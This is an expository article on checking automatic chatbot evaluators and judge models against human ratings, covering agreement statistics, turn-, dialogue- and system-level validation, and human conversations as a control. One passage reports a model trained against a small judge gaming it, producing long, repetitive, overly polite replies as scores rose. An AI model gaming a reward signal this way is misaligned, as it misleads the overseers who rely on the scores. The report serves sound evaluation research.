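# Checking an Automatic Chatbot Evaluator Against Human Judgement, With Human Conversations as a Control

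## What it means to validate an automatic evaluator

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores or labels a chatbot conversation or a single reply in it. The score may represent overall quality, a narrower quality such as coherence, or a fault such as flattery. Early evaluators counted the words a reply shared with a human-written one, which worked badly for dialogue. Many newer ones are judge models, which are large language models prompted to rate a conversation. Validating an evaluator means checking its scores against people's ratings of the same conversations.

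Programs do this work mainly because there is too much for people to read. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran judge models over 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025, looking for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. At five minutes a conversation, one full-time reader would need about sixty years. Privacy is another reason. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a sample of conversations with an automated pipeline, and no person read the messages, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Programs are also cheaper and more consistent than human raters, whose scores can shift with their mood, as Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) note in *Report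 from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*. However, they rated the programs of that time as far less accurate than people.

Validating an automatic evaluator's score means checking whether it matches the judgement of a person who reads the same conversation, and whether what it detects is specific to chatbots or just as common in conversations between two people.

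### The procedure

To validate an automatic evaluator, researchers first sample the conversations they mean to score, either at random from the whole pool or at random within groups, so that each chatbot or country is represented. This sample is the validation set. Several people then read each conversation and rate it by written instructions. They should not know which chatbot produced it, or whether a chatbot produced it at all, because knowing the source could bias their ratings. The average or majority of their answers is the human reference rating, and its reliability depends on how well the raters agree with one another. The researchers then run the evaluator on the same conversations, also without names, and compare its scores with the human reference ratings.

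The automatic evaluator and the human judges have to be rating the same quality. Mehri and colleagues point out that low agreement can mean they were measuring different qualities, in which case neither is necessarily wrong.

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of voice models that can listen and speak at once, checked its judge model, Claude Opus 5, against human experts. The judge never saw the name of the model it was judging. The researchers sampled 100 conversations across the different pairings of speakers. Five experts judged 140 speakers' parts in them, and their majority vote was taken as the human answer. The judge matched that majority on 89.3% of the parts, while the experts matched one another on 77–88%. This is a good result, though the comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority of five is more consistent than any one expert and so easier to match.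 Comparing each expert with the majority of the other four would have been fairer.

Small decisions made during validation can also raise the agreement figure. A later paper that shares Chatterji and colleagues' main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its researchers labelled about 50 conversations per country by hand and dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 194. The evaluator also has to score ambiguous conversations, so agreement on the clear cases probably overstates agreement on the whole pool.

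### Measures of agreement

The right measure depends on the kind of rating. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures for labels, weighted versions for ordered ratings such as a five-point scale, and correlation or error measures for continuous scores. However, researchers often use correlation for five-point ratings too.

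Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x is the human rating of each dialogue, y the evaluator's score, and x̄ and ȳ their averages, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The result runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Spearman correlation, or rank correlation, applies the same formula to ranks. The lowest score becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on, and tied scores share the average of their ranks. So it measures only how closely the two scorings agree on the order of the dialogues.

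A constant error doesn't change either correlation. Suppose people give four dialogues 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5, and the evaluator gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every score is one point too high, but both correlations equal 1 because each dialogue is as far from the evaluator's average as from the human average. This hardly matters for ranking chatbots, but it matters a great deal for claims about how good the average conversation is or how many fall below some threshold. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, addresses this by reporting the average signed difference between judge and human scores beside the correlation. In the example above, that difference would be +1.

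Some automatic evaluators correlate well with human scores but don't agree closely with them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judge models on 1,994 answers that three experts had also scored. Thirty-six of the models reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Only 27 of those also agreed with the individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better.

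Correlation can also make an evaluator look worse than it is. If nearly all the conversations are about equally good, the human ratings barely vary, and small errors can change the ranking. The same problem occurs with medical devices. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* describes a device whose blood-oxygen readings differed from the reference by only 0.6 percentage points on average but correlated poorly with it, because blood oxygen hardly varied among the people who wore it.

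For labels, the obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of conversations on which human and evaluator give the same answer. Its weakness is that two raters who both rarely flag anything will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect if each rater kept to their own rate of flagging but handed out the flags at random. Take 100 invented dialogues:

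| | Evaluator flags | Evaluator does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Human does not flag | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The two raters both flagged 2 of the 100 dialogues and both passed 88, so their raw agreement is 90%. Each rater flagged 7% of the dialogues, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or 0.8698. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23. Most of the raw agreement comes from dialogues that neither rater flagged. A program that never flagged anything would have a higher raw agreement, 93%, but a kappa of 0.

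Kappa depends heavily on how common the label is. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two tables with the same raw agreement of 85%. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where the two labels are about equally common and 0.32 in the one where one label dominates. In a third table, the raters agree on 90 cases out of 100, but kappa is slightly negative because they never agree on the rarer label. For this reason, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against comparing kappa values from different studies.

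Statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa. One, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.89 for the table of 100 dialogues above, where kappa gives 0.23. Because two respected measures differ this much, the four counts in the table are more useful than either. They show that the human flagged seven dialogues and the evaluator found two of them.

Counts for each label also help when there are more than two labels. *How People Use ChatGPT* describes a classifier that sorted conversations into asking, doing and expressing, and reports substantial overall agreement with the human labels. But when the classifier chose "expressing", the human label matched only 35% of the time.

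Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines it as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and can count a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. Unlike correlation, it falls when one rater is consistently harsher than the others.

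*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) reports both measures for judge models that scored 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers. It compares the models' scores with the speakers' own assessments of how well the conversation had gone. Working from transcripts, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen3.5-27B had similar rank correlations with those assessments (0.24 and 0.28), but their alphas were 0.07 and 0.25. Qwen2.5 consistently scored too low, which reduced its alpha but not its rank correlation.

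Pairwise accuracy ignores the scale of the scores and measures how often the evaluator gives the higher score to whichever of two conversations people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. The choice of pairs has a large effect. When Züfle and colleagues paired the most successful conversations with the least successful, Phi-4-Multimodal, the judge model with the highest rank correlation in their tests, ordered 93.6% of the pairs correctly. On a more general set of pairs, it ordered 66.3% correctly. Picking the longer transcript scored 83.2% and 61.3% on the same two sets, so pairwise accuracy is hard to interpret without a simple baseline like this one.

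### Replies, conversations and whole chatbots

Any of these measures can apply at three levels. At turn level, researchers compare scores for single replies, each read in the light of what came before it. At dialogue level they compare scores for whole conversations. At system level they first average all the scores of each chatbot and then compare the averages. An evaluator can do well at one level and fail at another, as in this invented example with three chatbots, two dialogues each and two replies per dialogue:

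| Chatbot | Dialogue | Human scores for the replies | Evaluator scores for the replies | Human average | Evaluator average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3, 5 | 1, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 4 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.33 across the twelve replies and exactly 0 across the six dialogues. But the human and the evaluator both give chatbots A, B and C average scores of 2, 3 and 4, so the system-level correlation is 1. This evaluator would therefore work well for finding the best chatbot, but would do no better than chance at picking out the bad conversations.

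Real evaluators can agree with human ratings much more closely at system level than at dialogue level. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested an evaluator called FlowScore on 2,200 conversations between people and chatbots. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.15 at dialogue level and 0.91 at system level. The system-level figure is higher mainly because averaging over hundreds of conversations largely cancels out the random errors of both the evaluator and the raters.

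However, averaging does not remove a lasting preference for one chatbot's style. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judge models choose between two replies in 4,000 cases where a user had already voted. All five agreed poorly with the votes case by case, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. Two of them still ranked the nine chatbots almost exactly as the voters did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.22 for GPT-6 Luna, which strongly favoured one company's models.

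System-level correlations are also calculated from very few data points. One of the data sets that Yeh and colleagues used contains replies from only two chatbots. Every evaluator with a system-level result on that data set has a correlation of either 1 or −1, because two points allow no other value unless there is a tie.

Agreement can also weaken between single replies and whole conversations. *BaatCheet* (2026), a study of translated dialogues in Indian languages, found that human and model judges agreed most on the accuracy of single utterances and noticeably less on qualities of the whole dialogue, such as how informal it was. Validation must therefore be done at the same level as the claim. A study that counts harmful conversations needs agreement at dialogue level, even if the system-level correlation is good.

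### Human conversations as a control

An evaluator could match human raters perfectly and still leave a false impression of chatbots. Suppose it finds needless flattery in 12% of chatbot conversations and the raters confirm every case. That number doesn't show whether chatbots flatter more than people do. Drug trials include a comparison group that does not get the drug because some patients recover without it. Conversations between two people can serve as a similar control for chatbots if the same raters and the same evaluator score them in the same way. If 11% of the human conversations also contain flattery, the chatbots account for very little of it, whereas a rate of 3% would leave a large difference to explain. The comparison works best when the two sets differ only in the chatbot. Züfle and colleagues came close to this by recording each of 40 flight-booking and rebooking tasks five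 times, with a human caller who spoke once to each of four AI systems and once to a human agent. If they had compared the AI calls with the chats between strangers instead, any difference might have come from the task. The evaluator must also apply the same standard to both kinds of conversation. If it scores every conversation one point too high, the difference between the groups stays the same, but if it scores only the chatbot conversations too high, it creates a difference that human raters would not see. Detecting that error requires checking the evaluator against human ratings of both kinds of conversation.

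## Correlation studies of dialogue metrics and judge models

Researchers have compared automatic evaluators with human raters since the 1990s. Agreement has ranged from almost none to about as much as human experts have with one another. The older evaluators are now mostly of historical interest, but judge models fail in several of the same ways.

### Task success and cost

Early dialogue systems did a definite job over the telephone, such as looking up a train. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed predicting a user's satisfaction from how well the system did that job and how much trouble the conversation took. In a train enquiry, the system has to learn the departure city, the arrival city and the rough time of travel, and the user has to learn when the train leaves. Task success is the kappa between the facts that actually came across and the facts that should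 have. The costs include the number of utterances and the number of times someone had to repair a misunderstanding. Users rate their satisfaction after the conversation, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, each cᵢ is a cost, and N puts all the measures on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ show how much users care about success compared with, say, a short call. Walker and colleagues use two train enquiry systems to illustrate how the better system depends on these weights. One confirms every detail and reaches a κ of 0.78, but needs 23 utterances for an enquiry. The other completes the same enquiry in 10 utterances, with a κ of 0.56.

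These figures were hypothetical, so they don't show how well the method predicts real satisfaction. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), researchers later applied it to three working systems: ELVIS for email, ANNIE for voice dialling and messaging, and TOOT for train timetables. When they fitted the regression to one system and tested it on another, it worked much better on TOOT than on ANNIE, so how well it generalised depended on the system. The method also needs a task with a right answer, which ordinary chat doesn't have.

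### Word overlap

Developers of chatbots for open-ended talk borrowed measures from machine translation instead, above all BLEU. BLEU compares the chatbot's reply with a reference reply, usually the one a person gave at that point in a recorded conversation. It counts how many of the reply's words also occur in the reference, then how many of its two-word sequences do, and so on up to length N, which is usually 4:

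BLEU-N = b · (P₁ · P₂ · … · P_N)^(1/N)

Pₙ is the share of the reply's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and b is a penalty for short replies. If any share is zero, the product is zero, so modern versions add a small smoothing constant.

Scoring a text by its word overlap with a reference works tolerably for translation, because good translations of a sentence tend to share many words, but a remark in a conversation can have many good replies with no words in common. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie. In the reference reply, the friend refuses and wants to do something active. A chatbot reply that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing is also a good answer, but its BLEU score is 0.

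To find out how much this matters, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical-help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: a random line from elsewhere, three replies from different programs and one that a person wrote for the study. Twenty-five volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two who agreed poorly with the rest. The table gives the rank correlations between several measures and the human ratings. METEOR resembles BLEU but also counts synonyms as matches, ROUGE uses the longest series of words that both replies contain in the same order, and word vectors are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

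| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic measures had a statistically significant correlation with human ratings on the Ubuntu replies. Even the better results on Twitter are suspect. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score noticeably above zero, so its correlation of 0.34 comes almost entirely from the smoothing constant, which gives a little credit for shorter matches. BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and very common words, so part of the agreement had come from matching words like "the". The correlation of 0.95 between two halves of the rater group is a demanding standard, because each half averages the opinions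 of 11 or 12 people. Pairs of individual raters agreed only moderately, with a median kappa of about 0.55.

A poor measure can still produce precise-looking results. On the Ubuntu data, the average of word vectors had no detectable relation to people's judgements of the replies, yet it gave one chatbot a score of 0.58 and another 0.13, each with a margin of error of 0.003. Those scores alone would make the first chatbot look far better.

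### Evaluators that learn from data

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, trained an evaluator called ADEM on human ratings. It scores a reply as follows:

score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

A neural network turns the conversation so far, the reference reply and the chatbot's reply into the vectors c, r and r̂. The first term is large when the chatbot's reply suits the conversation, and the second is large when it resembles the reference. The constants α and β bring the initial scores between 1 and 5. Training adjusts the matrices M and N to make the scores as close as possible to human scores.

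The researchers collected one rating for each of 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations and kept 616 of those replies for the final test. ADEM's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.43. It fell to 0.37 in a version without the reference reply and to 0.35 in a version without the conversation, so both inputs helped.

BLEU-2 had a correlation of 0.05 on the same test and 0.04 on all 4,104 replies, far below the 0.36 that Liu and colleagues found on 100 Twitter replies. A single rating is noisier than the average of 23, which lowers every correlation, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The earlier figure was probably too high by chance.

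ADEM's correlation with human ratings also needs a baseline. People tended to prefer shorter replies, and length alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.27 with their ratings, compared with 0.44 for ADEM. Lowe and colleagues had to balance the training data by length so that ADEM would not simply learn to favour shorter replies. Even so, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Re-evaluating ADEM* that merely reversing the order of the words could distort its scores, a weakness that was not apparent from its correlation on ordinary replies.

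ADEM needs thousands of human ratings for training. *Ruber* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) describes an evaluator that doesn't need them and combines two scores. One uses word vectors to measure how close the reply is in meaning to the reference. The other comes from a neural network trained on about 1.45 million exchanges from the Chinese forum Douban to tell a message's real reply from a random one. A reply can therefore score well because it suits the message, even if it is unlike the reference.

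Nine volunteers rated replies from two chatbots as bad, borderline or good. The arithmetic mean of the RUBER metric's two scores had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.49 for a chatbot that looked up existing replies and 0.45 for one that composed its own. The raters' average correlation with one another was 0.50 for the first chatbot and 0.47 for the second. By this standard RUBER looks almost as good as a human rater, but mainly because the raters did not agree very well with one another.

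*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) also needs no reference reply. It uses RoBERTa, a language model that can fill in hidden words. One part hides each word of a reply in turn and uses RoBERTa to compute the probability of the true word, which gives an indication of how natural the reply is. Other parts work like RUBER's neural network and estimate whether the reply belongs to the conversation, or to a fact that it should mention. A regression fitted to human ratings then combines these scores into one for overall quality.

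Mehri and Eskenazi tested USR on 60 conversations from each of two collections, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat, and had three people rate every reply. They report turn-level rank correlations of 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.48 on PersonaChat, although their main table lists 0.47 for USR on PersonaChat and 0.48 for one of its parts. They report system-level correlations of 1.0 on both collections.

That perfect score is much less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from ranking only a few sources of replies. Topical-Chat had five, a person and one chatbot run with four different settings for choosing words. PersonaChat had four, a person and three chatbots. A random ordering would be exactly right one time in 120 with five sources and one time in 24 with four. Two of the Topical-Chat sources also had nearly identical average human ratings, 2.40 and 2.39, so ordering them correctly was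 probably luck.

F-1, a much cruder measure that only counts shared words, also had a system-level correlation of 1.0 on PersonaChat, despite a correlation of 0.14 for single replies. Mehri and Eskenazi show that on Topical-Chat, a meaningless string of the ten most common words and punctuation marks gets a higher F-1 score than a trained chatbot. They recommend using USR alongside human evaluation during development, and advise against using it to claim that one chatbot is better than another.

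Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word in real text. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) compared it with human ratings across versions of Google's chatbot Meena. Raters marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Versions with lower perplexity got better ratings, and a linear fit explained 93% of the variation between versions (R² = 0.93). This result compares whole systems within one family of models, so a developer could use perplexity to choose between versions of Meena, but not to find which conversations went badly. Liu and colleagues had left perplexity out of their study because it doesn't score individual replies and doesn't work for chatbots that look up existing replies.

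### Judge models

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes part of DSTC12, the twelfth round of the Dialog System Technology Challenge, a competition for dialogue researchers. Teams built evaluators for whole conversations. Students talked to one of six chatbots for about 15 turns, on topics such as finding an apartment or something that was bothering them, and then filled in a survey about the conversation. The test set had 120 of these conversations, with ratings for ten qualities. The organisers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, partly so that teams could not simply prompt the strongest models.

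The best average rank correlation was 0.168, from the organisers' own baseline, a prompted Llama-3-8B. The two competing teams reached 0.150 and 0.136. These figures are generous because they average the absolute values of the correlations, in case a team had scored some quality in reverse. With the minus signs included, the baseline's average is 0.12.

Some of the low correlations have a simple explanation. The students and the judge model often answered different questions about a quality with the same name, as these examples from the baseline show:

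| Quality | What the students rated | What the judge model rated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repetition | How repetitive the chatbot was | Whether it avoided needless repetition | 0.39 |
| Overall | How the conversation was | The chatbot as a whole | 0.38 |
| Curiosity | How much it tried to get to know them | Whether it explored the topic further | 0.23 |
| Proactivity | Whether it moved the talk on to different topics | Whether it anticipated the user's needs | −0.02 |
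| Trust | Whether it seemed trustworthy | Whether it seemed trustworthy | −0.11 |

A chatbot can anticipate what a user needs without changing the topic, so the result for proactivity is not surprising. The result for trust is harder to explain, because the question was nearly the same.

The human ratings had problems too. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), who entered the competition, point out in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* that only one person rated each conversation. Only 54 of the 185 development conversations had ratings for all ten qualities. Some of the scales also changed. Relevance, for example, ran from 0 to 100 in the development data and from 1 to 10 in the test data. The team's trained evaluators agreed well with people on some qualities during development but did worse on the test. So did a hybrid that used, for each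 quality, whichever of two methods had done better in development. Because the sample was small, that method may have done better only by chance.

The organisers also noticed that every automatic evaluator gave Mistral, one of the six chatbots, relatively high scores, while people ranked it much lower. They think this is probably why the correlations fell so much between the development data and the test. Like GPT-6 Luna's bias towards one company's models in Han and Kim's study, this error does not average out over more conversations. Using several evaluators would not have exposed it either, since they all overrated Mistral.

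The models in DSTC12 were small, and much stronger judge models now exist. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, one of these, Claude Opus 5, answered yes, partly or no to the narrow question of whether a speaker kept to an assigned role, such as a doctor examining a patient. It matched the experts' majority on 89.3% of 140 speakers' parts when "partly" was counted as a yes. With the three answers kept separate, the rank correlation was 0.74, because Opus 5 answered "partly" more often than the experts did.

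The high raw agreement is not mainly due to chance. Opus 5 judged roughly 60% of all speakers in the benchmark to be in role. If the experts judged the same share of the sample to be in role, chance alone would give 52% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.78.

The researchers also tried Claude Sonnet 5, which matched the experts' majority on 85.0% of the parts. It matched Opus 5 on 91.4%, more often than either model matched the experts. These percentages imply that Opus 5 differed from the majority on 15 parts, and that Sonnet 5 gave the same answer as Opus 5 on 12 of those. Comparing only the two models would therefore have missed most of Opus 5's disagreements with the experts. The researchers checked the benchmark's other judged questions, such as whether a speaker had granted a request, only by comparing models.

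Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found much weaker agreement for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to train a language model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation, and needed a judge model to compare its predictions with the real replies. On 50 examples, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, even after a lot of work on the prompt. The correlation was above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information.

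They kept only meaning and completeness for the training. To save money, they replaced Opus 4.5 with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores on these two qualities correlated with those of Opus 4.5 at more than 0.5. The judge's scores rose steadily during training, but the replies became long, repetitive and excessively polite. In a blind comparison with the real replies, two people preferred the untrained model's reply, or something close to that, 36.5% of the time. The models trained with the judge won no comparisons.

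This resembles what happened to ADEM. The researchers had checked the judge on ordinary replies, and training then produced replies unlike any in that check. Opus 4.5 was harder to fool with the same tricks, but they did not use it for training, so it is unknown how well it would hold up if they did.

### Why the results vary so widely

The gap between 0.35 and 89.3% looks so wide partly because the first is a correlation and the second is a percentage of matching answers. Comparing 0.35 with 0.74 is fairer, and the difference is still large. A newer model may account for some of it, but the question being judged probably matters more. It is fairly easy to decide from a transcript whether someone playing a doctor behaved like one for one minute, but whether two replies have the same style is much more a matter of opinion.

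Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, provide the broadest evidence on this point. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, brings together 20 sets of human ratings with more than 70,000 items, and they tested 11 judge models on it. The models are old by now, but the comparison between tasks is still useful. These are some of the rank correlations for GPT-4o, the best of them on average:

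| Material | GPT-4o and people | One rater and all raters combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on school mathematics problems | 0.82 | not available |
| DailyDialog, everyday conversations | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Switchboard, telephone conversations | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| PersonaChat | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Chinese–English translation, 2023 | 0.17 | not available |

The right-hand column estimates how well a single human rater matches the combined ratings. People agreed less on Topical-Chat and PersonaChat than on the other conversations, but GPT-4o's correlation fell much further than theirs, so disagreement between raters explains only part of the drop. On Switchboard, the task was to rate how plausibly the last line belongs to the conversation, while the ratings for Topical-Chat and PersonaChat cover several qualities of a reply. Every model had low correlations on how engaging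 the reply was, which is one of the qualities people look for in a chatbot.

DailyDialog allows a direct comparison because JUDGE-BENCH and Gandhi and colleagues both drew examples from it. GPT-4o reached 0.69 on it in JUDGE-BENCH, while Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, reached 0.35 when the question was about style. The samples and raters were different, and Gandhi and colleagues' 50 examples give only a rough estimate, but the harder question about style was clearly still difficult for the newer model.

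The choice of model affects the correlation. Averaged over all the graded tasks in JUDGE-BENCH, the rank correlation was 0.50 for GPT-4o, 0.43 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.30 for Command R+. These averages differ much less than GPT-4o's correlations do from task to task, and no model was best at every task. Mixtral-8x22B, for instance, did better than GPT-4o at rating the quality of summaries. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not reliably help. Elizabeth and colleagues found that how much of the conversation they showed the judge model, and in what form, such as the first 40% or a summary, affected the correlations slightly more than which of three models they used.

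Correlations also fall when the conversations differ little in quality, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose an evaluator's scores equal the human ratings plus random errors. If the ratings have a standard deviation of s and the errors a standard deviation of e, the correlation will be about

r = s / √(s² + e²)

An evaluator with errors of a given size correlates less with human ratings when the ratings vary less. If its errors have a standard deviation of one point, the correlation is 0.83 when the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 0.29 when they have one of 0.3. The six chatbots in DSTC12 were all fairly capable, so their conversations may not have differed much in quality, which would have lowered the correlations. This doesn't explain BLEU's poor results, because Liu and colleagues deliberately included random lines and human-written replies to cover the whole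 range from bad to good.

A high correlation can also come mostly from a few extreme cases. In the USR study, the four chatbot settings on Topical-Chat had average human ratings between 2.29 and 2.76, while the person's replies averaged 4.80. An evaluator could get a high system-level Pearson correlation on these data just by scoring the person's replies well above the chatbots', even if its scores were no use for choosing between the chatbots.

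Strong results like Meena's can coexist with weak ones like DSTC12's because the level of analysis differs. Averaging hides many disagreements about single conversations. In the voice benchmark, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 gave different answers on up to 14% of items, depending on the question. But when the researchers averaged the answers for each model and partner, the two judges' results differed by only 0.04 on average, and both judges ranked the voice models in the same order every time.

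Finally, it matters whose ratings the evaluator has to match. The experts who checked Opus 5 judged a conversation they hadn't taken part in, as the model did. The students in DSTC12 rated their own conversations and may have reacted to things that a transcript doesn't show. The same is true of the strangers in Züfle and colleagues' study, whose assessments also agreed only weakly with the judge models' scores. In JUDGE-BENCH, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which the models also pick up, though they call this speculative.

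All the models in JUDGE-BENCH also agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text. The two kinds of text came from different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, good agreement on conversations between people is weak evidence that a judge model will do equally well on conversations with a chatbot.

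## How reliable the human ratings are

When an automatic evaluator disagrees with human ratings, the ratings may be wrong. With only one rater per conversation, as in DSTC12, a few careless or unusually strict people can lower even a perfect evaluator's correlation with the ratings. Researchers have therefore tested human ratings too, by collecting them in different ways, from different people, or twice.

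### Ways of collecting ratings

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of measuring paid online workers' preference between two chatbots. In two, workers chatted with one chatbot, marked each reply as it came and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. In a third, workers saw a reply from each chatbot at every turn and chose the better one. For the last two, other workers read two finished conversations side by side and chose the better speaker. One method used chatbots' conversations with a person, and the other used conversations that each chatbot had held with itself.

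The chatbots were all versions of Facebook's BlenderBot. The full model has 2.7 billion parameters and writes fairly long replies, because its developers set a minimum length. The researchers compared it with a version without that minimum, with a version about a thirtieth of the size, and with one that had learned only from Reddit posts and had no further training on dialogue. This is how often the full model won on the question of whom people would prefer to talk to:

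| Method | Against the version without a minimum length | Against the small version | Against the Reddit-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choosing between two human–bot conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choosing between two chatbots' conversations with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marking each reply of one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
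| Rating one chatbot's whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

If the full model is the best, a higher figure means a more sensitive method, and no method was the most sensitive for every pair. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length are easiest to see when two conversations are side by side. The Reddit-only version often gave replies that made little sense in context, which people probably notice most during the conversation.

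However, the full model may not always be better. Earlier tests had found no significant difference between it and the small version, and its wins over the version without a minimum length may partly reflect a preference for long replies. The researchers also counted the turn-by-turn votes in the way that gave the widest gaps, ignoring the opening turns and awarding each conversation to the chatbot that won more of the rest. A simple count of all the votes gives 80% instead of 93%, and 63% instead of 74%.

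When people rated a single chatbot, their final scores depended more on the last few replies than on earlier ones. The scores also varied so much with the day of collection that the researchers had to test all four chatbots at the same time. It would therefore be risky to compare chatbot conversations with human conversations that other people rated in a different month.

Another option is to count specific behaviours. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), 46 students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns each with four chatbots. Paid annotators then rated eight qualities, such as consistency, from 1 to 5, and compared pairs of conversations on the same qualities. They also marked every chatbot reply for 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself or ignoring what the user had just said. A second annotator repeated the work on 100 of the conversations.

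The annotators agreed better on most of the behaviours than on most of the ratings. Counts of the behaviours also distinguished the chatbots better in many cases. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the number of self-contradictions differed significantly for five of the six pairs of chatbots. The 1-to-5 ratings of consistency differed significantly for two pairs, and the side-by-side comparisons for one. For relevance, though, counting was no more sensitive than rating.

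Part of the better agreement may come from training, because annotators had to pass a test on practice conversations before they could count behaviours. Counting took about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with 3 minutes for rating the whole conversation on all eight qualities. Finch and colleagues still consider the plain rating an efficient way to measure overall quality, and recommend the counts for finding a chatbot's particular strengths and weaknesses. An evaluator that looks for a single fault, such as flattery, has a task closer to finding particular weaknesses than to measuring overall quality.

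Even noisy ratings can produce stable averages. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* by running the same study twice. Each online worker talked to six chatbots and rated them from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun. One of the six was a decoy that gave random, garbled replies. The researchers dropped everyone whose ratings did not clearly put the decoy below the real chatbots, about 30% of the workers in the first run and 44% in the second. They also adjusted the remaining scores for how strict or lenient each worker was.

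The ratings of two workers who passed this check typically had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but the average scores of the ten real chatbots had a correlation of 0.969 between the two runs. The statement about whether the chatbot seemed robotic had the lowest correlation of the seven, at 0.646. BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.88 with the average scores from this study, so noise in the human ratings cannot explain why BLEU does so badly.

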